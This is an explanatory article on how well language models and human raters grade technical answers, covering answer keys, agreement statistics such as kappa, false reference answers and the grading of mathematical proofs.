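# Judging whether a language model's technical answers are correct: model graders, human raters and the regress of evaluators

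## What does it mean to grade a technical answer?

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to text. ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. People ask them questions about mathematics, programming, engineering, science and finance, and the models produce far more answers than qualified people have time to check. Developers and researchers therefore often have a second language model check the answers. It reads the question and the answer and gives a verdict. This raises the questions of whether the second model's verdicts are right and how anyone would find out.

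Grading a technical answer means deciding whether it is correct. An answer is technical if it is right or wrong regardless of what the reader prefers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published MT-Bench, a set of 80 test questions that mixes technical questions with matters of taste. One task is to write an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and readers can reasonably differ over which of two posts is better. Another is to find f(2) for the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, and the only correct answer is 0. Whether an answer is actually correct is called its ground truth, which is distinct from anyone's verdict, even an expert's.

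### Why the grader often does not know the truth

Anyone who knows school algebra can work out f(2) in a minute. Harder questions have equally definite correct answers, but a grader may have no practical way to find them.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, written largely by a model it had not made public. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says that mathematical statements are true or false with almost no ambiguity, but also that a senior colleague found the manuscript on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release, because a sign error invalidated the argument in one and affected two related ones. That argument was already invalid when it was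 released, before anyone knew about the error. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof that a computer can check step by step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and he worries about the larger share that no computer has checked.

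Even experts do not settle such cases quickly. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI ran a model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems that mathematicians devised to test AI systems. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI concedes that correctness on problems of this kind "is hard to establish without expert review". It had been confident about one of its attempts but later had to class it as incorrect (Digital Watch, *OpenAI model revises proof claim*). Part of the difficulty is that the mistakes can be hard to spot. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes proofs that overstate a known result they cite, or that have the crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation.

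The time grading takes is a problem even when the material is elementary. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied feedback that language models wrote on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Experts can judge whether such feedback is valid, but labelling the output of five models took an estimated 200 person-hours, or six to seven minutes per program for each model.

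A grader also has to know what to check, because an answer has no definite correct grade until the grading question is specified. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, imagines a chatbot that explains correctly who qualifies for a government scheme but omits the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are accurate, while another fails it because a citizen who followed it would miss the deadline. Similarly, in mathematics, a theorem can be true while the proof offered for it is broken, so a grader who checks the conclusion and one who checks the argument can reach different verdicts on the same manuscript.

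### How a grader gives a verdict

A grader is whoever or whatever gives the verdict on an answer. A human grader is a rater, and a large language model (LLM) that grades answers is an LLM grader. Most papers call the practice of grading with an LLM "LLM-as-a-judge". Zheng and colleagues introduced that name and carried out what they describe as the first systematic study of the practice, although they mention earlier attempts, including a blog post of their own. Histories of the practice therefore usually start with their MT-Bench paper.

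The simplest way to grade an answer is to accept or reject it, as Jain and colleagues' graders did when they marked each piece of feedback valid or invalid. A grader can also score an answer on a scale, as the MT-Bench graders did when they rated single answers from 1 to 10. Or a grader can compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one, with a tie allowed. Zheng and colleagues note that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems compared, while scores on a scale may miss small differences and may drift when the grading model changes.

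Asking a grader to choose between two technical answers has a further defect, which one of their own examples shows. The puzzle stated that oranges cost more than apples and less than bananas, and asked whether bananas then cost more than both. They do, but both answers said "false". The grader, OpenAI's GPT-4, described both as accurate and chose the one with the clearer explanation. The format let it pick either answer or declare a tie, but not record that both were wrong, so a preference between two answers gives less information than a verdict on either one.

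In any of these forms, the grader may also receive a reference answer, or answer key, to compare against. The key is assumed to be correct but may not be. For their mathematics questions, Zheng and colleagues had the grading model first solve each problem on its own, then showed it its own solution as the reference answer. How well models grade depends a good deal on how much a key helps and what happens when it is wrong.

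An LLM grader works from a prompt that a program assembles for each item. The MT-Bench prompt for comparing two answers begins by instructing the model to act as an impartial judge. It tells the model to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and not to favour an answer for its position or length. The question follows, then the two answers between labelled dividers. The model must write a short explanation and end with a letter in double square brackets, A or B for the better answer or C for a tie. A program extracts the letter and either discards the rest of the reply or keeps it for people to read. For mathematics, the prompt narrows the criteria to correctness and helpfulness, and one version tells the model to solve the problem itself before comparing the answers.

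Accuracy is one of six criteria in the general prompt. A grader that follows the prompt can choose a wrong answer because it is deep, detailed and creative, so its verdicts don't measure correctness unless someone rewrites the instructions. Graders also sometimes fail to give a usable verdict. In the study by Jain and colleagues, about 9.7% of the graders' outputs had missing or mismatched fields, so the program that collected the verdicts could not assign a label.

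### Agreement and correctness

Researchers usually test a grader by comparing its verdicts with people's. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 raters, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties and inconsistent votes, GPT-4 agreed with the raters on 85% of comparisons, and the raters agreed with one another on 81%. With those votes included, GPT-4's agreement with the raters was 66%. This result did much to gain acceptance for LLM graders, but it measures agreement about which answer people preferred. Preference is most of what there is to measure in a travel blog post, but a grader of technical answers could match human votes perfectly and still be wrong whenever the humans are.

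Tallam, writing in the Hindustan Times, gives the example of five reviewers who share the same misunderstanding, so they agree consistently but are all wrong. In measurement science, consistency is called reliability, and measuring the right thing is called validity. Reliability is easier to establish because checking it requires only a second set of verdicts.

A grader can repeat a mistake in the answer it is grading. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to grade two answers to the question of how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. There are 19, running from −14 to 4. One answer gave 19, while the other found the correct range but miscounted and gave 20. The prompt told GPT-4 to solve the problem independently first, but its solution reproduced the faulty answer's working, including the miscount, and it judged 20 correct. When the researchers gave GPT-4 only the question, it answered 19.

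That a grader gives consistent verdicts is also weak evidence that they are correct. A grader that always picks the first of two answers is perfectly consistent, even if it reads neither. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) ran 21 LLM graders repeatedly on the same items. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, reproduced their own verdicts with a reliability above 0.95 but strongly favoured answers in one position on the page.

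### One thousand answers

A grader can agree with the truth most of the time and still miss most mistakes. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are correct, and a grader accepts 96% of the correct answers and 75% of the wrong ones. It is right about 889 of the 1,000 answers but catches only 25 of the 100 wrong ones.

The grader accepts 864 of the 900 correct answers, so its true positive rate (TPR), the share of correct answers it accepts, is 0.96. It rejects 25 of the 100 wrong answers, so its true negative rate (TNR), the share of wrong answers it rejects, is 0.25. It accepts 939 answers in all, 75 of them wrong. It agrees with the ground truth on 864 + 25 = 889 of the 1,000 answers, or 89%.

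That figure sounds good because correct answers make up nine tenths of the set, and a grader that likes to accept will be right about most of them without discriminating at all. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that takes this into account. Norman and colleagues give the standard formula:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. To find $p_e$, suppose the grader still accepted 93.9% of answers but chose them at random. It would accept about 845 of the 900 correct answers and reject about 6 of the 100 wrong ones, so it would be right on about 851 of the 1,000 and $p_e$ is about 0.85. The actual grader is right on 889, about 38 more than chance, and a perfect grader would be right on all 1,000, about 149 more than chance. Kappa is 38/149, or about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect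 agreement.

Two other graders on the same 1,000 answers make the contrast clearer.

| Grader | Correct answers accepted (of 900) | Wrong answers rejected (of 100) | Right verdicts (of 1,000) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grader above | 864 | 25 | 889 | 0.25 |
| One that accepts everything | 900 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| A stricter one (TPR 0.88, TNR 0.97) | 792 | 97 | 889 | 0.58 |

A grader that marks every answer correct beats the example grader on raw agreement. The strict grader only ties with the example grader, although it catches 97 errors and the example grader catches 25. Someone who saw only the number of right verdicts would have no reason to prefer the strict grader.

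The grader's errors make its verdicts less useful. Someone who uses only the accepted answers still gets 75 wrong ones in 939, or 8%, compared with 10% without grading. Of the 61 rejected answers, 36 are correct. Someone who uses the grader to measure the answering model's accuracy would get 93.9% instead of 90%. If a worse model gave only 800 correct answers, the grader would accept 918 of its answers (768 correct and 150 wrong), so a gap of 100 correct answers between the two models would shrink to a gap of 21 accepted answers.

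Kappa only partly fixes this, because it also depends on the share of answers that are correct. If 500 of the 1,000 answers were correct, the example grader's agreement would fall to about 60% and its kappa to 0.21, even though its TPR and TNR would be unchanged. Those two rates together describe the grader best, and readers need to know how many answers were wrong to interpret a single agreement figure.

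The invented rates are close to real ones. Most of the 14 graders that Jain and colleagues tested had a TPR above 96%, and their TNR was typically below 25%, in a set where only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) finds a similar pattern with newer ones. It reports an agreement of about 0.90 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which found only about 39% of the faulty items. Its items were grammar tests, so the result applies to technical answers only by analogy. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for all 21 of their graders. When they computed raw agreement, they left out items that people had called a tie, which may account for part of that gap.

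All the figures in the example compare a grader with the ground truth, so computing them requires knowing which 900 answers are correct. Researchers who lack that knowledge compare the grader with another grader, but agreement between graders can be a poor measure of their accuracy. Two copies of the example grader agree on all 1,000 answers, for a kappa of 1, and both accept the same 75 wrong ones. Two graders that are just as good at finding errors, but whose mistakes are independent, agree on about 893 answers, for a kappa of about 0.07, which is barely better than chance.

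So we have three questions to answer. Can language models grade technical answers, with or without an answer key? Can anyone keep human raters accurate over thousands of answers? And how can we tell whether either is accurate, if we can only test a grader by comparing its verdicts with those of another grader whose own accuracy is unknown?

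## Does a language model need an answer key to grade well?

Language models grade short technical answers well when they have a correct answer key. Without a key they do clearly worse, and worst on questions they would have answered wrongly themselves. The main experiment behind that second claim used models that newer ones have replaced, so its exact figures are out of date. The reason for the result is less likely to go out of date, because a grader without a key has to get the correct answer, or evidence about it, from somewhere else.

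### Grading with a correct key

Short factual answers are the easiest case. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, used OpenAI's GPT-5 to mark language models' answers to general-knowledge questions. GPT-5 received the question, the model's answer, and either the one correct answer or a list of acceptable ones. A person then marked a sample of 50 answers from each model for each type of question. GPT-5 agreed with that person on 98.0% of the answers to questions with a single correct answer, and on 99.3% where several answers were acceptable. The models got about 77% of the single-answer questions right on average, so a grader that accepted every answer would have agreed with the person only about that often. One person did all the checking, but judgments such as whether "Robert Zimmerman" and "Bob Dylan" are the same man leave little room for dispute.

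Technical explanations are harder to compare with a key, because two correct ones can share hardly any words. Prakash, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *QUARCH*, wrote and collected 2,671 questions on computer architecture, the design of processors and memory systems. Some of the questions need a written answer. One shows a short program and asks whether an observer could learn anything about its data from how long it takes to run. The researchers drew 100 such questions at random, collected 925 answers from ten models, and had 11 experts mark them. A third expert decided when two disagreed, and a partially correct answer counted as incorrect. The LLM grader was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" mode, and it had the reference answer. It matched the experts' consensus on 89.4% of the answers, while the experts agreed with one another on 90.9%. (The paper's introduction gives a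 lower figure for the model, 85.5%.)

By the researchers' counts, the grader accepted 453 of the 504 answers that the experts accepted, a TPR of 0.90, and rejected 374 of the 421 that the experts rejected, a TNR of 0.89. Kappa is about 0.79. This grader was far better at catching errors than most of the graders in Jain and colleagues' study, though on a different task.

The 89.4% figure measures the model's agreement with the expert consensus, while the 90.9% figure measures agreement between two experts, so their closeness doesn't show that the model marks as well as an expert. The first two experts disagreed on 84 of the 925 answers, and each time the consensus went against one of them. An average expert therefore differed from the consensus on about 42 answers, or 4.5%, while the model differed on 98, or 10.6%. This comparison slightly favors the experts, because their own votes made the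 consensus. The model was probably somewhat less accurate than a single expert, but close enough to be useful when nobody can pay experts to mark everything.

According to the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 51.8% of the harder questions correctly, but its grades matched the experts' on nine answers in ten. Having the answer key presumably explains the difference, but confirming this would require repeating the grading without the key and keeping everything else the same.

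### Taking the key away

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) ran that comparison in *No Free Labels*. They took 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and added 160 new ones on business and finance, each of which took about an hour to create. Six models answered all 200 questions, which gave 1,200 answers. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each answer. They had a handwritten reference answer and could use any source except a chatbot. If any part of an answer was wrong, they had to mark the whole answer wrong. The researchers dropped the roughly 13% of answers on which the analysts reached no consensus or agreed that they were unsure, and kept 1,036.

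One of the new questions shows how much work a key can save. A company leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each year, and the question asks how the lease affects its accounts for 2023. The payments total $21,000, or $10,500 a year, and nine months of the lease fall in 2023, so the expense is $7,875. The company has paid only $3,000 of that by the end of 2023, so it records the other $4,875 as owed. A grader with the key can look for those two amounts, while a grader without it has to know that the accounting standard allows this simple treatment for low-value items and has to count nine months rather than twelve.

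The MT-Bench questions already had keys, written by GPT-4, but Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The standard formula gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl|\,0(1-3) + (-1)(3-0) + 3(0-1)\,\bigr| = \tfrac{1}{2}\,|-3-3| = 3$$

GPT-4 set up the formula correctly but wrote the second term as 3 instead of −3. The terms cancelled, so the reference answer gave the area as 0 and the three points as lying on a line. A grader that followed this key would have rejected every correct answer. The researchers corrected all 15 by hand before continuing.

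Five of the six models then acted as graders; the smallest, Gemma 2 2B, did not reliably produce verdicts in the required format. Each grader marked every answer under three conditions: with no key, with its own answer to the question as the key, and with the human-written key. It gave five verdicts per answer in each condition, and the majority verdict counted. The table gives each grader's kappa with the analysts' verdicts, first over all questions and then over only the questions the grader itself had answered wrongly.

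| Grader | All: no key | All: own answer as key | All: human key | Answered wrongly: no key | Answered wrongly: own answer as key | Answered wrongly: human key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Phi 4 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
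| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

The human key helped every grader. GPT-4o's kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.68 over all questions. On questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly, kappa rose from 0.21 to 0.67. It graded these questions not much better than chance without the key, but about as well as the rest with it. On questions it had answered correctly, kappa rose only from 0.46 to 0.59. The margins of error for the wrongly answered questions are wide, about 0.12 either way for GPT-4o, but the effect is far larger than that and appears in all five graders.

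A model's own answer is a poor substitute for a human key, because it is wrong on the questions where the grader needs help. This was clearest when graders chose between a correct and an incorrect answer. With its own answer as the key, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.14 on the others, a difference that the combined kappa of 0.64 doesn't show. A model that grades its own work has a further problem, since its key repeats the mistake it is supposed to catch. Krumdick and colleagues found that graders wrongly accepted their own answers more often than other models' answers, and the gap was especially large with a self-written key or no key.

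An answer key helps a model grade if it is correct, whether or not a person wrote it. One test compared human keys with GPT-4o's own verified answers, using questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Human keys gave a kappa of 0.69 and GPT-4o's answers gave 0.61, which was not a statistically significant difference. A key from an unrelated question gave 0.50, about the same as no key (0.46), but a key deliberately edited to contain a mistake gave 0.21, much worse than no key.

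A good key can also matter more than a good grader. When marking answers one at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, had a kappa of 0.63 with human keys, while GPT-4o had 0.52 with keys it wrote itself. When choosing between two answers, GPT-4o with its own keys stayed ahead, 0.64 to 0.56. The grader does contribute something beyond the key. The best program that simply chose whichever answer most resembled the key reached 0.38, while the weakest LLM grader with the same keys reached 0.50.

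One weakness of this design is that the analysts who supplied the "true" verdicts worked from the same human-written keys that the graders later received, so a key would raise agreement between analyst and grader even if it were wrong. The researchers had each new reference answer verified at least twice, which makes it unlikely that many were wrong, and the result with verified GPT-4o answers suggests that the wording of the human keys didn't cause the improvement. But the improvement may be somewhat smaller when measured against the correct verdicts than against the analysts' verdicts.

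Graders without a key tend to give wrong answers too much credit, according to *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026), as cited in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026). For anyone who plans to use the accepted answers, accepting wrong ones is more dangerous than rejecting correct ones.

A key saves expert time because it can be used to grade every answer to its question. An hour spent on a finance question is enough to grade six answers in this study, and thousands if the question goes into a public test. But someone who asks a model a real question usually has no key, because they wouldn't need to ask if they knew the answer. The case for using LLM graders without a key depends on the claim that checking an answer is easier than finding it.

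### Is checking easier than solving?

For some problems, checking an answer is plainly easier than finding one. To find the factors of 8,051 by dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on through the primes, you have to get as far as the 23rd prime, 83, but you can check the answer 83 × 97 with one multiplication. If someone claims that x = 2 solves 4x³ − 9x − 14 = 0, you can substitute 2 for x and confirm that 32 − 18 − 14 = 0. You don't need to know how they found the 2, or be able to find it yourself. Computer scientists call a large class of yes-or-no problems NP because every "yes" has evidence that can be checked quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in this class can't be solved quickly, although nobody has proved it.

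A small change to the question can remove this advantage. Suppose the claim is that x = 2 is the *only* real solution. Substitution shows that 2 is a solution but doesn't rule out others. To check the claim, a grader has to factor the expression into (x − 2)(4x² + 8x + 7) and show that the second factor is never zero, which is most of the work of solving the equation. Claims that something is the largest, the cheapest or the complete list are hard to check for the same reason.

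Many technical answers are just a number, without any working. In the lease question, a grader can't check $7,875 by substituting it into an equation, so it has to work out the expense again. GPT-4 had the same problem when it graded a count of the integers that satisfy |x + 5| < 10, and it copied the answer's miscount. If an answer includes its working, the grader can check each line, which is often easier than producing it, but the grader may also copy mistakes from the working. Whether models can reliably check long arguments, such as mathematical proofs, is a separate question.

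It can be easier to show that an answer is wrong than to show that it is right. The faulty key for the triangle placed the three points on a line, but the line from (0, 0) to (−1, 1) goes up to the left and the line from (0, 0) to (3, 3) goes up to the right, so the area can't be 0. A grader can see this quickly without knowing the area. To confirm that the area is 3, a grader has to calculate it, ideally by a different method, which is unlikely to repeat a sign error made in the first. For example, the two sides that meet at the origin are perpendicular and have lengths √2 and 3√2, so the area is half their product, which is 3.

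Some answers depend on facts that the grader can't work out. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that looked up three passages to answer a question about the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, then replied that the passages didn't allow it to determine the cost. An LLM grader given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the grader was also given the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. On a larger set of such cases, three graders had a balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates, where guessing scores 0.5) of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source material and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Using a more expensive grader didn't make up for missing sources, even though the most expensive cost at least ten times as much as the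 cheapest. This October 2026 work comes from a company, Hosho, and concerns text based on documents, so it applies most directly to technical answers that rely on a manual, a standard or a data sheet.

So the argument that checking is easier holds when the answer comes with its own evidence but fails for a bare result. How often models benefit from it in practice has to be tested. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* on the assumption that a model which can't reliably answer a question will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times, kept those it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. This gave 350 pairs: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming. Each grader judged every pair twice, in opposite orders,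 and got no credit if its verdict changed.

GPT-4o scored just slightly better than random guessing, even though it had produced the correct answer itself at least once and only had to recognise it. It should have done well if checking were much easier than solving. As Tan and colleagues acknowledge, the method puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage, because they selected questions on which it in particular was unreliable. The result is also two years old, so it is weak evidence of how current models would score. It is still a good demonstration that a model can produce a correct answer without being able to pick it out.

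The experiment by Krumdick and colleagues supports the same view. With a human key, GPT-4o graded answers to the questions it had gotten wrong just as well as it graded the rest. Its poor grading of those answers without a key was therefore due to lacking the correct answer, not to the questions being harder to mark. Even without a key, its kappa of 0.21 was above zero, so it caught some errors in answers to questions it couldn't solve. This is what one would expect if a few wrong answers contradict themselves or fail a simple check.

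Newer models would answer more of those 200 questions correctly, so they would presumably grade them better without a key. But people move on to harder questions as models improve, and they don't need much help grading questions that every current model gets right. A grader also tends to be cheaper and weaker than the model it grades, since it has to run on every answer. Krumdick and colleagues expect the grader's verdicts to become less informative as the gap between the two models widens.

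### When the grader disagrees with the key

A key is only useful if the grader uses it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether graders do this by giving them false keys. For a question whose answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the false key might name another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or a random person unconnected to football. Each grader then marked two answers against the false key, one that matched it and one that gave the true answer. A grader that follows its instructions should accept the matching answer and reject the true one.

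Most of the 13 graders often failed to do this. The effect was largest on SciQ, a set of school-level science questions, where GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the original keys to 49.8% with random false keys, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 96.0% to 36.2%. With false keys, a grader that ignored the key would get both answers wrong and score 0%, while one that rejected both would score 50%. GPT-4o's score is close to that of a grader that rejects both, and Lee and colleagues report that graders went wrong mainly by rejecting answers that matched the false key.

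The failures suggest that graders override a key when it contradicts an answer they would give with high confidence. Absurd false keys caused more trouble than plausible ones, and questions about permanent facts caused more than questions about facts that change. The problem almost vanished when the false key was the grader's own wrong answer. Larger models did not generally follow the key more closely. A firm instruction to follow the key reduced GPT-4o's loss on SciQ only from 49 percentage points to 34, and asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.

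Training a model to reason seems to have a different effect from asking it to. One version of Qwen 3 30B lost 49 points on SciQ, while the version trained to think before answering lost 14. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. GPT-5 came out in 2025 and OpenAI has newer models, so the large failures in this study mostly came from graders that few people would choose today.

Lee and colleagues treat every override as an error, which makes sense if the grader's job is to apply the key. A school may want answers marked according to this year's syllabus, or a company may have information about its own product that the model lacks. But if the aim is to find out whether an answer is correct, a grader is right to ignore a false key. With the original MT-Bench keys, a grader that always followed the key would have used a faulty standard on 15 of 40 questions. GPT-5's tendency to follow the key keeps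 its own mistakes from overriding a correct key, but it also carries the key's mistakes into the verdicts.

The false keys in the study by Krumdick and colleagues had nearly the opposite effect from those on SciQ. Graders in that study mostly followed the key and rejected correct answers, and only occasionally caught the error and overruled the key. The difference probably comes from the questions. Most models can reliably recall basic science facts, but they have no strong prior for how much a company should record for a telephone lease, and a key with one altered step looks like a correct solution. If this is right, graders resist false keys on easy questions, where a person would spot the mistake anyway, and accept them on the hard questions where errors in a key are most likely to go uncorrected.

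A sensible way to catch faulty keys is to have the grader solve each question before it sees the key and report any difference. An expert can then check only the questions where the two differ. This would have a fair chance of exposing the faulty key for the triangle question, where a competent model gets 3 and the key gives 0. It won't find errors that the grader and the key share. Well-known tests also contain faulty keys, which matters to anyone hoping to use them as ground truth.

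### Correct answers that the key leaves out

A key can also be accurate but incomplete. Feng and colleagues examined EVOUNA, which contains answers to general-knowledge questions and verdicts based on reference answers. Two people looked up the facts for 400 of the answers without seeing the keys, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers estimate that about 30% of the answers EVOUNA marks as incorrect are correct, while only about 4% of those it marks as correct are wrong. A match with the key was therefore good evidence that an answer was right, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong.

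This problem is worst when a program simply compares an answer's text with the key. In a pilot study by the same researchers, exact matching rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. When Tan and colleagues built JudgeBench, they found that automatic checkers had marked some correct solutions as wrong because of small differences in format. A language model handles such differences much better, but it can recognize a correct answer missing from the key only by drawing on its own knowledge.

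This study is one of the few to use graders from late 2026. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which compared each answer with the list of reference answers, accepted about 80% of the correct answers and rejected about 97% of the wrong ones. It was too strict, whereas graders without a key are usually too generous. Feng and colleagues then had the grader accept any answer that matched the key and, for the rest, consult a short note compiled from Wikipedia. A separate step wrote the note from the question alone, so that the answer under review could not influence the evidence. If the note didn't settle the matter, the grader used its own knowledge.

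The grader gave each answer a score from 0 to 1, and the new procedure reduced its average error on correct answers from 0.20 to 0.08. Its average error on wrong answers rose from 0.03 to 0.07. Even without the Wikipedia note, the procedure had a lower overall error than comparison with the key alone, so a recent model's own knowledge is of some use when an answer doesn't match the key. But the procedure cost about four times as much, and it was less accurate on the answers that EVOUNA had marked as correct, where the key was usually adequate. The results also depended on the model. With OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra as the grader, the procedure's average error across correct and wrong answers was no lower than that of simple comparison, although it was still better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Terra also declined to score between 8% and 13% of the answers under the simpler prompts.

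These were trivia questions, and an answer key is less likely to omit correct answers when a technical question has one numerical result. But many technical questions have several correct answers. For example, if students must give a whole number whose square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 8, the key might list 3, but 5 is also right, because 25 is 3 × 8 + 1. A grader can check this by doing the division, without using the key. Design questions can't be checked this way. In one of Prakash and colleagues' examples, the task is to find a way to predict which instruction a processor will need next. Several quite different designs could be good, and a reference answer describes one of them.

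A single reference answer helps less when a question has more acceptable answers, and it can even make grading worse. Kumar and colleagues found that a key helped on questions with one answer. For news summaries, where many versions are acceptable, the grader did best with the original article alone. The article improved the grader's precision, the share of flagged errors that were real, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that improvement, presumably because the grader began to flag differences from the reference as errors. For a design question, a list of requirements that any good answer must meet is likely to be a better key than one good answer.

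## How well do language models grade mathematical proofs?

Language models grade mathematical proofs much less reliably than they grade short answers, mainly because they are too lenient. In a study of more than 1,300 university-level proofs, the strongest of seven graders accepted 38% of the proofs that experts had rejected. Models grade better when they have a marking scheme. They can also rank proof-writing systems well, even though their individual grades are often wrong.

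*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a grader of short answers and proofs. Given an answer key, the model agreed with human graders on 98.9% of 800 short answers to olympiad problems. Without a key, it sorted 1,000 olympiad proofs into four grades and matched human experts on 44.3%, compared with about 25% for guessing. The missing key and the finer grades explain some of this difference, but proofs are also inherently harder to grade.

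### Why a proof is harder to grade than an answer

Someone might argue as follows that n³ − n is divisible by 24 for every positive odd number n. The expression equals (n − 1)n(n + 1). Both n − 1 and n + 1 are even, so the product is divisible by 4. One of any three consecutive numbers is a multiple of 3, so the product is also divisible by 6. Therefore it is divisible by 4 × 6 = 24.

Every statement about n³ − n in this argument is true, including the conclusion, but the last step, from divisibility by 4 and 6 to divisibility by 24, doesn't follow. The argument only shows that n³ − n is divisible by 12, since 12 itself is divisible by both 4 and 6 but not by 24. A grader who only checks whether each statement is true will miss the mistake. The grader has to check whether each statement follows from the earlier ones, and a single failure can leave everything after it unproved.

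The repair takes one line. Since n − 1 and n + 1 are consecutive even numbers, one of them is a multiple of 4, so their product is a multiple of 8. Because 8 and 3 have no common factor, a multiple of both is a multiple of 24.

A valid proof can also look very different from this one. For n = 1 the expression is 0, which is a multiple of 24. Moving from n to the next odd number, n + 2, increases the expression by 6(n + 1)². Since n + 1 is even, its square is a multiple of 4, so each increase is a multiple of 24. This proof never factors the expression, and a grader comparing it line by line with the first one would find almost nothing in common.

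Markers might disagree about how much credit the faulty argument deserves. One might see a nearly complete proof that left out a remark about multiples of 4, and another a proof that relies on a false rule of arithmetic. Competitions try to settle such questions in advance with a marking scheme, usually on a scale from 0 to 7. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru et al., 2025) includes one for a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). It gives 1, 2, 2 and 2 points for the four stages of the argument. A proof with a flaw in the final lemma can get at most 5 points, one that stops after the second stage can get at most 3, and stating relevant theorems earns nothing by itself. The marker still has to decide whether a given flaw is minor or fatal.

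### University-level proofs

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports the largest of these tests of proof graders. Five models tried to prove 272 statements from ten fields, at the level of late undergraduate and early graduate courses. Forty-eight experts with doctoral-level training spent more than 1,000 hours grading the proofs. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. They scored proofs from 0 to 1, and a proof needed at least 0.9 to pass, which meant that it was complete apart from minor gaps in the explanation. Their instructions were to give full credit to any complete proof, whatever method it used.

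Seven LLM graders then scored the same proofs. For each problem, they used a rubric that GPT-5.2 Pro had drafted and the experts had revised. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. The table gives the published rates for three graders. The last two columns, and the share of good proofs that Llama and GPT-5.2 Pro rejected, are calculated from those rates.

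| Grader | Proofs passed | Failing proofs accepted | Good proofs rejected | Wrong verdicts per 1,000 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2.5% | 258 | 0.28 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 211 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 8.7% | 181 | 0.56 |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was the closest to the experts', but GPT-5.2 Pro made fewer grading mistakes. Out of every 1,000 proofs, DeepSeek-V3 accepted about 128 that should have failed and rejected about 83 that should have passed, and these errors largely cancelled out in its pass rate.

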